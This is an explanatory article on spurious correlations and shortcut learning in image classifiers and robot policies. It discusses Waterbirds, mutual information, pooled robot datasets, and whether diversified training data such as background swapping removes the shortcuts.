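# Training-data diversity as a remedy for spurious correlations

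## Spurious correlations and the case for more varied training data

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a property of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but may not hold where the model is later used. In a common example, most photographs of cows show pasture, so a model trained on them can score well by detecting grass, but then it misses a cow on a beach. Developers usually respond by retraining on more varied examples, such as cows on sand and pastures without cows. They hope that once grass no longer predicts cows, the model will have to rely on the animal itself.

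The answer that comes with each training example ("cow") is its label. A cue is any property of the input that a model can use to predict the label, and the intended feature is the property the designers want it to use, here the shape of the animal. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes many failures as shortcuts. In one of the more serious cases, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and a hospital's pneumonia rate predicts fairly well whether a given patient has the disease.

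"Spurious" has two senses. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, either because it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both of the others. Machine learning researchers more often mean that the correlation breaks when the setting changes. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that 44% appealed to a failure to generalise, while 4% used a causal definition. A correlation can be spurious in the first sense but not the second. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so neither causes the other, but the link is very stable and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well.

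For retraining, the relevant sense of "spurious" is "unstable." In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on how the model will be used. A program that will only ever distinguish cows in pastures from camels in deserts can rely on the landscape.

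### How standard training arrives at the grass

Standard training means minimising the average error on the training set. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Given *n* pairs of an input *x* and a label *y*, the procedure looks for the model *f* with the smallest value of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's answer departs from the label. An optimiser adjusts the model in many small steps, most of which lower this average a little. Nothing in the formula separates the grass from the cow. Both are patterns of pixels, and either can bring the average down.

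Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which an image classifier is trained on labelled pictures where most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The classifier reduces its training error with a "simple cheat", labelling pictures of green landscapes as cows and pictures of beige landscapes as camels.

A model may rely on the landscape, even though the animal predicts the label at least as well, partly because the landscape is easier to learn. According to *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a model under standard training prioritises an unintended cue when that cue is strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn than the intended one. Grass is a large patch of green, while a cow's outline changes with posture and angle. The other reason is that standard training minimises average error. Suppose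 grass gives the right answer for 95 pictures in 100. Once the model has learned to use grass, learning the shape of a cow mostly helps with the other five, which are a small part of the average.

Testing usually doesn't expose the problem, because developers make the test set by holding back a random part of the same collection, which has about the same proportion of cows on grass. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that they trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules work on test pictures that follow the same pattern, so it is impossible to tell from the score which one the network uses. When the researchers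 broke the link between shape and position, accuracy fell to chance.

If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, that difference is a sign that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that pooling the pictures and shuffling them randomly erases this evidence.

The well-known cow pictures come from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial image tagger labelled an alpine cow "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a picture of cows at the seaside included no animal. To measure the problem systematically, Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten places in the American Southwest. It misidentified 19.06% of the animals in new pictures from those places and 41.04% in pictures from nine others. A developer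 who tested only at the original sites would have underestimated the error elsewhere by more than half. The scenery is probably not the whole explanation, because when the pictures were cropped to a box around the animal, the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new sites (19.56%) as at the original ones (8.14%).

### Groups and the Waterbirds dataset

To see whether a model relies on a particular cue, researchers group the examples by label and cue value, so that all waterbirds on land, for example, form one group. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

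The standard test dataset for spurious correlations is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of existing photographs, labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird", and pasted each bird onto a picture of ocean, lake or forest. In the training set, about 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, water or land. The shares below are calculated from the exact counts in *ExMap* (2024).

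| Group | Training images | Share | Background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | right |

A rule that uses only the background, predicting "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95.0%. Answering "landbird" every time would give 76.8%. The 240 images the background rule gets wrong are exceptions, meaning training examples in which following the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The rule's worst-group accuracy is zero because it misclassifies every landbird on water and every waterbird on land.

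Average accuracy hides this because it weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the data. A model could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 percentage points.

Sagawa and colleagues spread each kind of bird equally over land and water in their test set so that the rare groups would have enough images to measure. When they reported average accuracy, they weighted the groups by their training proportions. With standard training, ResNet-50, a widely used image network, reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group. The gap also appeared in datasets that weren't made by pasting images together. Accuracy at identifying hair colour in celebrity portraits, where the cue is gender, was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. For judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, where the cue is words like "never", it was 82.5%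 on average and 65.7% in the worst group.

These worst-group figures vary greatly with the training settings, so comparisons between papers need some care. When the same researchers stopped training on Waterbirds after one pass through the data, ResNet-50 scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% in its worst group, which is close to what the background-only rule would get.

The dataset also mislabels three species of landbird as waterbirds, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes. On any dataset, worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone has thought to define. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) show formally in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that minimising the worst error over known groups does not directly control the error in an unidentified group. On Waterbirds,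 a model that relied on some third cue could do well in all four groups if that cue worked equally well in each.

### Ways to diversify

Diversification means changing the training data so that an unintended cue varies more. Developers can collect new examples, for instance by photographing cows on beaches or adding camera sites. They can edit the examples they have, as in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). They can also generate new material. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) used an image generator to create four new surroundings for each training image. Or they can resample, which repeats the rare combinations of label and cue without adding new pictures. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller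 and Berens, 2026) did this with medical scans. Altering existing examples, by cutting and pasting or with a generator, is also called augmentation.

When a group is small, resampling can repeat the same few examples many times. For the 56 images of waterbirds on land to match the images of landbirds on land in number, each would have to appear about 62 times.

Results for these methods often mix the effect of the data with the effect of other changes. Yadav and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds, against 70.8% for standard training. But their method also trains the network to represent the same bird similarly in different surroundings, and then puts extra weight on whichever group has the highest error. In their comparison, that weighting reaches 91.6% without any new pictures.

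### The argument in four premises

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) made an early case for variety in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted a robot to locate objects on a table after training only in simulation. With enough variability in the simulator, they wrote, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". So they gave the objects, table, floor and robot random, deliberately unrealistic textures, and varied the lights and camera. Because colour and texture changed at random from one training image to the next, only size and shape could identify an object. On real webcam images, the detector located simple geometric objects to within about 1.5 cm on average.

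Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, explain in causal terms why this should work. Animal and landscape are correlated because something outside the picture, such as the country where the photographer was working, affects both. Physically moving cows into the desert would break the correlation. If an experimenter sets the landscape *d*, knowing it gives no information about the animal *y*, so p(*y* | do(*d*)) = p(*y*). Randomly altering the landscape in existing pictures simulates this intervention, provided the alteration changes every feature that the landscape produces and leaves the animal's features alone.

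Put together, the case for diversification rests on four premises:

1. The model uses the cue because the cue predicts the label in the training data.
2. The new data end that prediction.
3. The new data neither leave nor create another unintended cue that predicts the label.
4. Training then settles on the intended feature.

If all four conditions hold, the retrained model recognises a cow by its shape, on any background. Much of the appeal is practical, because developers don't have to change the training method or understand how the model works internally.

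Premise 1 follows almost directly from how standard training works, but it doesn't explain why the model relied on the grass when the cow's shape also predicts the label. If the reason is that the grass was easier to learn, then removing it will lead the model to rely on the next easiest cue, which may or may not be the shape.

Premise 2 can be stated exactly for Waterbirds. In the training set, landbirds make up 98.4% of the birds on land backgrounds and 14.8% of those on water backgrounds. If the landbirds and the waterbirds were each split evenly between the two backgrounds, both figures would be 76.8%, the overall share of landbirds, and the background would carry no information about the type of bird.

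Premise 3 concerns everything else in the picture. In the stars and moons example, randomising the position would have left the number of white pixels as good a guide as shape. Ilse and colleagues concede that in real applications, usually no one can verify that an alteration has changed all the features that come with a setting. They argue that a partial alteration can still improve results. That is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than premise 3.

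A model can fit its training examples without learning a rule that carries over to new ones. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence classified essentially every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but still misclassified 40% of the test images in its worst group. This result does not refute premise 4, because the background still predicted the label in that training set. But a perfect training score on the exceptions is poor evidence that the model has stopped using the shortcut.

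## Which kind of diversity breaks a spurious correlation

The case for diversification assumes (premise 2) that the new data stop the cue from predicting the label, but whether they do depends on the kind of diversity they add. Researchers use "diversity" to mean at least four things: more examples, a wider range of cue values, overlap (the same cue values occurring with different labels), and statistical independence of cue and label. The number of examples and the range of cue values can both grow while the correlation stays perfect, as the invented counts below show. Each cell gives the number of cows, then the number of camels.

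| Training set | Grass | Snow | Sand | Rock | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 / 0 | – | 0 / 50 | – | 1 bit |
| More examples | 500 / 0 | – | 0 / 500 | – | 1 bit |
| Wider range | 25 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 0 / 25 | 0 / 25 | 1 bit |
| Overlap | 45 / 5 | – | 5 / 45 | – | 0.53 bits |
| Independence | 25 / 25 | – | 25 / 25 | – | 0 bits |

In the original set, the rule "cow if grass, camel if sand" is always right, and it stays right with ten times as many pictures. Adding snow and rock backgrounds only makes the rule a little longer. When the animals' landscapes overlap, the rule fails on some pictures, here ten in a hundred. The landscape becomes useless for guessing the animal only when the two are independent.

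A wider range can still help with a different problem. A model that has never seen snow may do badly on a cow in snow whether or not it uses the landscape as a shortcut. *OoD-Bench* (2021) formally separates the two problems. In a diversity shift, some values occur in only the training data or only the test data. In a correlation shift, the same values occur in both, but with different probabilities. Adding new landscapes helps with a diversity shift, but new combinations of landscape and animal are needed to address a correlation shift.

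### Measuring the correlation in bits

The last column of the table gives the mutual information between the label *Y* and the cue *Z*:

$$I(Y;Z)=\sum_{y,z}p(y,z)\,\log_2\frac{p(y,z)}{p(y)\,p(z)}$$

The mutual information between the cue and the label is the amount by which knowing the cue reduces uncertainty about the label. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely answers. In the Waterbirds training set, the uncertainty about the type of bird is 0.78 bits, because landbirds are much more common than waterbirds. Knowing the background reduces that uncertainty by 0.54 bits.

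*Change is Hard* (2023) compares datasets using normalised mutual information, 2*I*(*Y*;*Z*) / (*H*(*Y*) + *H*(*Z*)), where the entropy *H* is the total uncertainty about a variable, in bits. It is 0 when cue and label are independent and 1 when each determines the other. It can mislead because it also falls when the cue merely takes more values. The "wider range" set above and Waterbirds both score 0.67, but a rule based only on the background makes no errors on the "wider range" set and 240 on Waterbirds.

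Neither version accounts for the model. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) point out that mutual information reflects only how often cue and label occur together, not how easily a model can learn either of them. For example, a model that receives greyscale images cannot use colour, however well colour predicts the label.

### Robot datasets that share nothing

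The clearest study of these distinctions is *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings pooled from many separate projects. A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into arm movements. It learns by imitating recorded demonstrations. Three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment consistently went for a Coke can when they were told in simulation to put a spoon on a towel. The spoon task came from one of the pooled sub-datasets and the Coke task from another.

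Only 165 of the collection's 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset. The scenes and camera angles also differ between sub-datasets, so a policy can often infer from an image alone which sub-dataset the image comes from, and therefore which tasks are likely.

Xing and colleagues put this into a formula. Suppose two laboratories contribute equal amounts of data and have no task and no camera angle in common. Within each laboratory, task and angle are independent. Let *C* be the sum of four entropies, those of the task and of the camera angle in each laboratory. The normalised mutual information between task and angle in the pooled data is then

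$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

The camera angle always identifies the laboratory, which is one of two equally likely options, so the raw mutual information is 1 bit. Pooling also adds 1 bit each to the average within-laboratory entropies of the task and the angle. The two total entropies therefore sum to *C*/2 + 2, and dividing 2 by that sum gives the formula.

With one task and one angle per laboratory, *C* = 0 and the normalised value is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles in each laboratory, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so *C* = 8 and the normalised value falls to 1/3. But the raw mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. In the second case, the angle still identifies the laboratory, which narrows eight possible tasks to four.

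The change from *C* = 0 to *C* = 8 matters because 2 bits of uncertainty about the task now remain, and the policy needs the instruction to resolve them. But a higher *C* doesn't guarantee that uncertainty remains. If each laboratory films its single task from four angles, *C* = 4 and the normalised value drops to 0.5, although the angle still identifies the task every time.

Lowering the raw mutual information requires overlap between the laboratories. It is zero if both perform the same tasks in the same proportions, even if each keeps its own camera angles. Xing and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the normalised value, and this bound reaches zero when the laboratories share all tasks and all angles. Their proof tacitly assumes that the shared tasks and angles are equally common in both laboratories, and the bound can fail without that assumption.

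Suppose each laboratory records 100 demonstrations of tasks A and B from a left and a right camera. One does task A 90% of the time and uses the left camera 90% of the time, while the other does each 10% of the time. Task and camera are independent within each laboratory. Pooled, they are not:

| Task | Left camera | Right camera |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 18 |
| B | 18 | 82 |

The cameras overlap completely across tasks, but camera and task still share 0.32 bits of mutual information, and guessing the task from the camera is right 82% of the time. Pooling data from different hospitals can create a correlation in the same way.

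### Testing robots on new pairings

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a simulator with tabletop tasks for a robot arm. In each task the arm had to put a bowl on a red plate, but the bowl's starting position and the wording of the instruction varied. They used 200 demonstrations per task, and filmed one set of starting positions from one range of camera angles and another set from a different range. After training, they swapped the camera ranges between the two sets.

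People then watched a video of each trial and scored it 1 if the robot clearly carried out the task paired with that camera angle in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, such as reaching midway between two positions, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even if it failed. The shortcut degree is the average of these scores.

The experiments tested three policies. Diffusion Policy, which uses only images, and MiniVLA, a small model that also takes instructions, learned from scratch. The third, π0, had already trained on large robot datasets. For all three, the shortcut degree fell when the researchers widened the range of angles within each sub-dataset or moved the two ranges closer together. Success on the swapped pairings rose from zero, though usually only after the shortcut had weakened. Adding more starting positions helped MiniVLA and π0, which take instructions, but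 not Diffusion Policy, perhaps because it has no instruction to rely on instead.

These results don't cleanly separate the effect of range from that of overlap, because widening two ranges around fixed centres also brings their edges closer together. The researchers also chose the settings to find the point where behaviour changes, so the curves show that such a point exists but give little indication of how much variety a real dataset needs.

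Mutual information also cannot explain the effect of distance, because two ranges that don't overlap identify the sub-dataset equally well whether they are near or far apart. Xing and colleagues attribute the effect to ease of learning. They show that, in a simple linear model, moving a cue's values in the two sub-datasets further apart makes the first training steps favour that cue more strongly. This fits Bell and colleagues' objection to mutual information as a measure.

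In one experiment, more varied training data made the policy worse. Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each of ten tasks its own viewpoint, and MiniVLA's success on new pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. They tested on the same positions and viewpoints in both conditions. The camera angle carried 1 bit of information about the task when five tasks shared each viewpoint, but log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, when each task had its own, which is enough to identify the task. Varied game levels that leave the coin in the same place have a similar flaw.

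This can happen by accident, as in one sub-dataset of Open X-Embodiment, where people moving about in the background changed the scene at about the same times as the robot changed tasks. Differences in how fast human demonstrators move can also interfere with policy learning, according to *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), which reports that a greater variety of tasks helped more than additional demonstrations of each task.

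### A third object as a bridge

In the basic version of the real-robot test, Xing and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 of doing the same with a snack bag, all from the right. They fine-tuned π0 (trained it further) on these recordings, then tested each instruction with the other camera. One remedy they tried was to add demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras. The other was to use an image generator to produce each existing picture as it would look from the opposite camera.

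| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut degree | Success on swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| One camera per object | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated viewpoints | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The success of the third object is surprising because most of the correlation remains. The robot still never saw the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. If the third object supplied a third of the demonstrations, split evenly between the cameras, the mutual information between camera and task would fall only from 1 bit to 0.67. But each camera now occurred with two different tasks, so the picture alone no longer determined the task. The policy had to use the instruction to fit the training data, and it then also used the instruction with the old objects.

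Generated viewpoints should in principle help more, since they show every object from both sides. Their lower score may reflect flaws in the images, but with about ten trials per condition, the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't include a policy trained on the same number of extra demonstrations without the shared views, so part of the third object's benefit may come from having more data.

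The researchers also tested cutting objects out of one scene and pasting them into another. The shortcut degree fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation.

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, mixed real recordings with generated versions that had new backgrounds and lighting. Adding generated data made the policies more robust up to a point, but too much made their predictions less stable.

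Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their real-world tests are small and may miss other kinds of failure. They did not try augmentation on a dataset as large as Open X-Embodiment, where cost and flawed images would be bigger problems. They also did not identify which cues the policies trained on that dataset use.

### How much overlap is enough

Two later studies support the view that a policy learns to use the instruction when the same scene occurs with several tasks. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on LIBERO without instructions. In the three parts of the benchmark where each scene has only one task, the policy succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of trials. In the fourth part, where each scene has several tasks, it succeeded in 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for a policy that received instructions.

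They explain this with a bound on mutual information. If ℓ is the instruction, *a* the action and *v* the image, then

$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

The left side measures how much the instruction helps predict the action once the image is known. The right side measures how much uncertainty about the instruction remains once the image is known. When each scene has only one task, the right side is zero, so the instruction adds nothing. Standard training then does nothing to make the policy use it.

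In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested policies trained in the usual way, with instructions, by asking for new but feasible tasks in familiar scenes. On average, π0.5, a successor to π0, completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the task it had learned for that scene in 60.9%. When the researchers removed the object used in the old task, success on one set of new instructions rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

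Full independence is expensive. Five factors with ten values each, such as table texture and camera position, give 100,000 combinations. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, asked which of these a developer can skip. They compared several ways of covering every value without covering every combination:

- "Diagonal" changes all factors at once and never reuses a value, so there is no overlap.
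- "L" starts from one basic setting and changes a single factor at a time, leaving the others at their basic values.
- "Stair" also changes one factor at a time but keeps the earlier changes, so neighbouring batches of data share most of their values.

With two factors in simulation, all three strategies came close to the results of covering all 100 combinations, with a fifth as many changes. When Diagonal varies table texture and object position, it pairs each texture with exactly one position, so the two are perfectly correlated, but the policies still handled new combinations well. This is evidence against a simple reading of Xing and colleagues. Locating an object may be easier than memorising ten arbitrary pairs. With all five factors, however, only Stair clearly beat choosing combinations at random.

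Gao and colleagues collected demonstrations on a real robot in one kitchen and tested in two others. Policies also trained on an existing robot dataset succeeded in 31 of 40 trials with Stair, 24 with L, and 1 when the new demonstrations had no variation. Without the existing dataset, Stair succeeded in none of the 40 trials and L in 11. So the overlap a developer has to supply probably depends on what the model has already learned.

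Varying one factor thoroughly can also leave a policy dependent on another that stays fixed. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, used the stair pattern to vary camera positions. The policies inferred the camera's position from the table and floor, which stayed fixed relative to the robot. When the researchers varied those as well, in both training and testing, success fell on all six simulated tasks for the policy they compared. Supplying the camera's position as an extra input recovered much of the loss.

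### The same data with different models

Xing and colleagues changed the data but largely kept the model designs the same. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) repeated the viewpoint test with more models. With two tasks filmed from widely separated angles, π0 carried out the wrong task in 99% of swapped trials, while SmolVLA, a much smaller model, did so in none. The correlation was the same for both models, so the dataset alone does not determine whether a model takes a shortcut.

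Despite its low shortcut rate, SmolVLA completed the right task in only 10% of those trials. In a real-robot test, it never followed the colour of a cup when only the colour indicated the task, but it took the shortcut in 27.5% of swapped trials when the background indicated the task too.

Gerigk and colleagues then changed the training procedure without adding data. Their method keeps disturbing the visual features that reveal the task, so the instruction becomes the more reliable cue. It cut π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its success on swapped pairings from 0% to 48%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tuned the method's strength using performance on swapped pairings.

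Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, tested varied data with and without an added training objective that separates the task from the look of the scene. Their basic policy had a shortcut degree of 0.73 and no successes on swapped viewpoints. A second version had first trained on recordings with altered viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting, and had also learned to predict a video encoder's compressed representation of what comes next. It still had a shortcut degree of 0.65 and no successes. With the added objective, the shortcut degree fell to 0.05 and success reached 58%.

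In a separate test with changed cameras, lighting, backgrounds and image noise, using the altered recordings alone gave 38.2% success, compared with 69.1% for the full method. But the variety was added in the earlier stage of training, and in the viewpoint test the later fine-tuning data again tied each task to a camera angle. The result is therefore weak evidence against diversifying the fine-tuning data, which Xing and colleagues did with their third object.

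## Whether varied backgrounds stop an image classifier from using the background

Making a cue independent of the task takes a very large number of recordings with robots, but it is much easier with photographs because a program can cut an object out of one picture and paste it into another. So if diversification works anywhere, it should work on a classifier that relies on the background.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They sorted part of it into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and called the result ImageNet-9. An algorithm then traced the object in each picture. To make background-only images, they cut out the object and filled the hole with copies of a strip of the scenery beside it. They avoided using a neural network to fill the hole because it might have learned,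 for example, that a gap in a flower usually contains an insect.

In the Mixed-Same test set, each object appears on the background of another picture of the same class, so a dog is still in a place typical of dogs. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a randomly chosen class. Both sets have rough edges around the objects and traces of the old scenery, so the difference in accuracy between them, the gap, comes from the class of the background. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would exaggerate the gap, because cutting and pasting also makes objects harder to recognise.

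The researchers trained ResNet-50 separately on each kind of picture. Accuracies are in per cent, and the gap is in percentage points.

| Trained on | Original photographs | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 20.2 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 23.0 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | −0.2 |

Training on random backgrounds removed the gap. When the researchers tested the network trained this way on backgrounds with no object, it classified 15% correctly, close to the 11% expected from guessing. The network trained on the original photographs classified 41% correctly.

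Accuracy on the original photographs fell from 86.0% to 73.2%. About 11 of the 13 points lost probably come from the cutting and pasting rather than from ignoring the background, because the network trained on Mixed-Same could still use the background and reached only 75.0%.

Training on unusual backgrounds does not stop a classifier from using the background if those backgrounds still predict the label. Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on pictures in which each class always had the backgrounds of one particular other class. It scored 78.1% on new pictures of that kind but 48.5% on Mixed-Same, where each class had its normal backgrounds. The network had learned to associate each class with its new backgrounds.

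Adding more ordinary photographs reduced the gap much less than using random backgrounds did. With about four times as many photographs, the gap was still 14.3 points, and it hardly changed in a separate experiment with training sets of different sizes.

Changing backgrounds can also help when the training pictures have no labels. In self-supervised learning, a network learns to give two altered versions of the same picture similar internal representations, and it can match them by their backgrounds. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, replaced the backgrounds in some of these versions. For the training method MoCo-v2, they also added pictures of a different object on the same background, which the network had to tell apart from the first. The gap fell from 11.1 to 3.8 points for MoCo-v2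 and from 6.6 to 4.6 for BYOL, a method that doesn't use such contrasting pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by about one to two points for both.

In ordinary training with labels, the same changes did not clearly improve accuracy (76.6% at best, against 76.4% without them). This is weak evidence about whether the network still used the background, because the background still helps to predict the label in the ImageNet test photographs.

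### Swapping backgrounds automatically

In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer turn the idea into a procedure that needs little manual work. On Waterbirds it has three steps:

1. **Find the bird.** A person divides each of 287 training images into a 16-by-16 grid and marks the squares that contain the bird, which takes a little over four hours in total. A small network learns from these to mark the birds in all the other images.
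2. **Fill the hole.** The procedure uses a strict mask to cut out the bird, so that little scenery comes with it, and a generous mask to remove the bird from its background, so that no part of it stays behind. An image generator then fills the hole.
3. **Paste.** The procedure rotates, resizes and shifts the bird, then pastes it onto a background chosen without regard to the bird's label.

The procedure chooses a background by picking one of the two classes at random, then taking the background of a random training image from that class. It therefore doesn't require labels for which backgrounds show water. Since nearly all waterbirds in the training images are on water and nearly all landbirds are on land, birds of both classes end up on water about half the time. The mutual information between background and label falls from 0.54 bits to zero, as premise 2 requires.

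Swapping backgrounds can put any of the 1,113 waterbirds on any land background, while resampling can only repeat the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land.

Roder and Schweighofer trained ResNet-50 once on the full training set and once without the 240 birds on mismatched backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
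|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Standard training with heavy generic augmentation | 74.3 | 15.9 |
| Extra weight on the worst group | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| Background swapping | 93.0 | 92.2 |

Background swapping works almost as well without the exceptions as with them. Methods that try to make better use of the exceptions do worse without them. One of these, which retrains only the network's last layer, dropped from 90.7% to 15.1%. With a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, swapping reached 90.8% with exceptions and 89.8% without.

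If bird type and background always match in the training images, the label "waterbird" could refer to either the bird or the water. The person who marked the birds in 287 images supplied the missing information. The result therefore supports diversification guided by someone who knows the intended feature, but it doesn't show that variety alone would reveal that feature.

Waterbirds is also an easy test for a method based on pasting. Its test images are pasted together too, so training on images with unnatural edges and odd placement is no disadvantage.

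### Dogs, vehicles and ordinary photographs

Roder and Schweighofer also used *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), a dataset without pasted objects. Lynch and colleagues used an image generator to make about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, such as jungle, snow and beach. They then captioned the pictures with a second model and discarded any whose caption lacked important words such as "dog".

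In one of Spawrious's two designs, called one-to-one, each breed has its own background in most training pictures (97% in one part of the training data and 87% in another). The remaining pictures of all four breeds share one background. That background carries no information about the breed, so these pictures push the model somewhat toward using the dog's appearance. In the test pictures, each breed appears against backgrounds it never had in training.

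In the many-to-many design, two dog breeds share two backgrounds during training, and the other two breeds share two different ones. The background therefore narrows the four breeds to two, and the model must use the dog's appearance to tell those two apart. In the test, the pairs swap backgrounds, so the background always points to the wrong pair.

Roder and Schweighofer also made a similar many-to-many dataset, with generated pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four kinds of surroundings. The figures are again worst-group accuracy in per cent.

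| Dataset | Standard training | Heavy generic augmentation | Background swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, one-to-one, easy | 89.1 | 31.6 | 88.9 |
| Dogs, one-to-one, medium | 34.5 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| Dogs, one-to-one, hard | 71.7 | 25.9 | 81.4 |
| Dogs, many-to-many, easy | 81.1 | 50.9 | 92.6 |
| Dogs, many-to-many, medium | 50.7 | 28.5 | 78.0 |
| Dogs, many-to-many, hard | 51.3 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| Vehicles | 9.5 | 2.1 | 87.2 |

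Swapping backgrounds beat standard training in six of the seven tests and roughly equalled it in the other. The improvement on vehicles was very large. On the dogs, though, worst-group accuracy stayed well below 90% in four of the six tests. One possible reason is that some breeds are hard to tell apart. Another is that the generator draws the dog and the scene together, so light from a snowy landscape may remain on the dog's coat after the background is removed.

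*ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) applied background swapping to ordinary photographs, using all of ImageNet. It also varied the object's size and position, and mixed the new pictures with the originals. For one small vision transformer, accuracy on the normal ImageNet test rose from 79.1% to 81.4%. The accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds shrank for every transformer tested, on ImageNet-9 and on CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs with common and uncommon surroundings. Most of this reduction came from better accuracy on the unfamiliar backgrounds.

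So the lower accuracy that Xiao and colleagues found on ordinary photographs is avoidable. Including original images in the mixture probably helps, since it raised accuracy by 12.5 points in a step-by-step comparison. But it also brings back some of the correlation between background and object. If half of the Waterbirds training images were originals and half had swapped backgrounds, the background would still carry about 0.11 bits of information about the bird.

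### Why generic augmentation does not help

Developers routinely augment images by flipping them, cropping them or changing their colours. These changes are useful for many purposes, but a photo of a cow on grass still shows a cow on grass after it is flipped. Adding altered copies, however many, therefore barely changes the mutual information between background and label.

The heavy augmentation in Roder and Schweighofer's comparison made results worse on most of the tests. Besides changing colours, it combined pictures in two ways. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportions. CutMix replaces a rectangle in one picture with a rectangle from another, and weights the two labels by the area each picture occupies.

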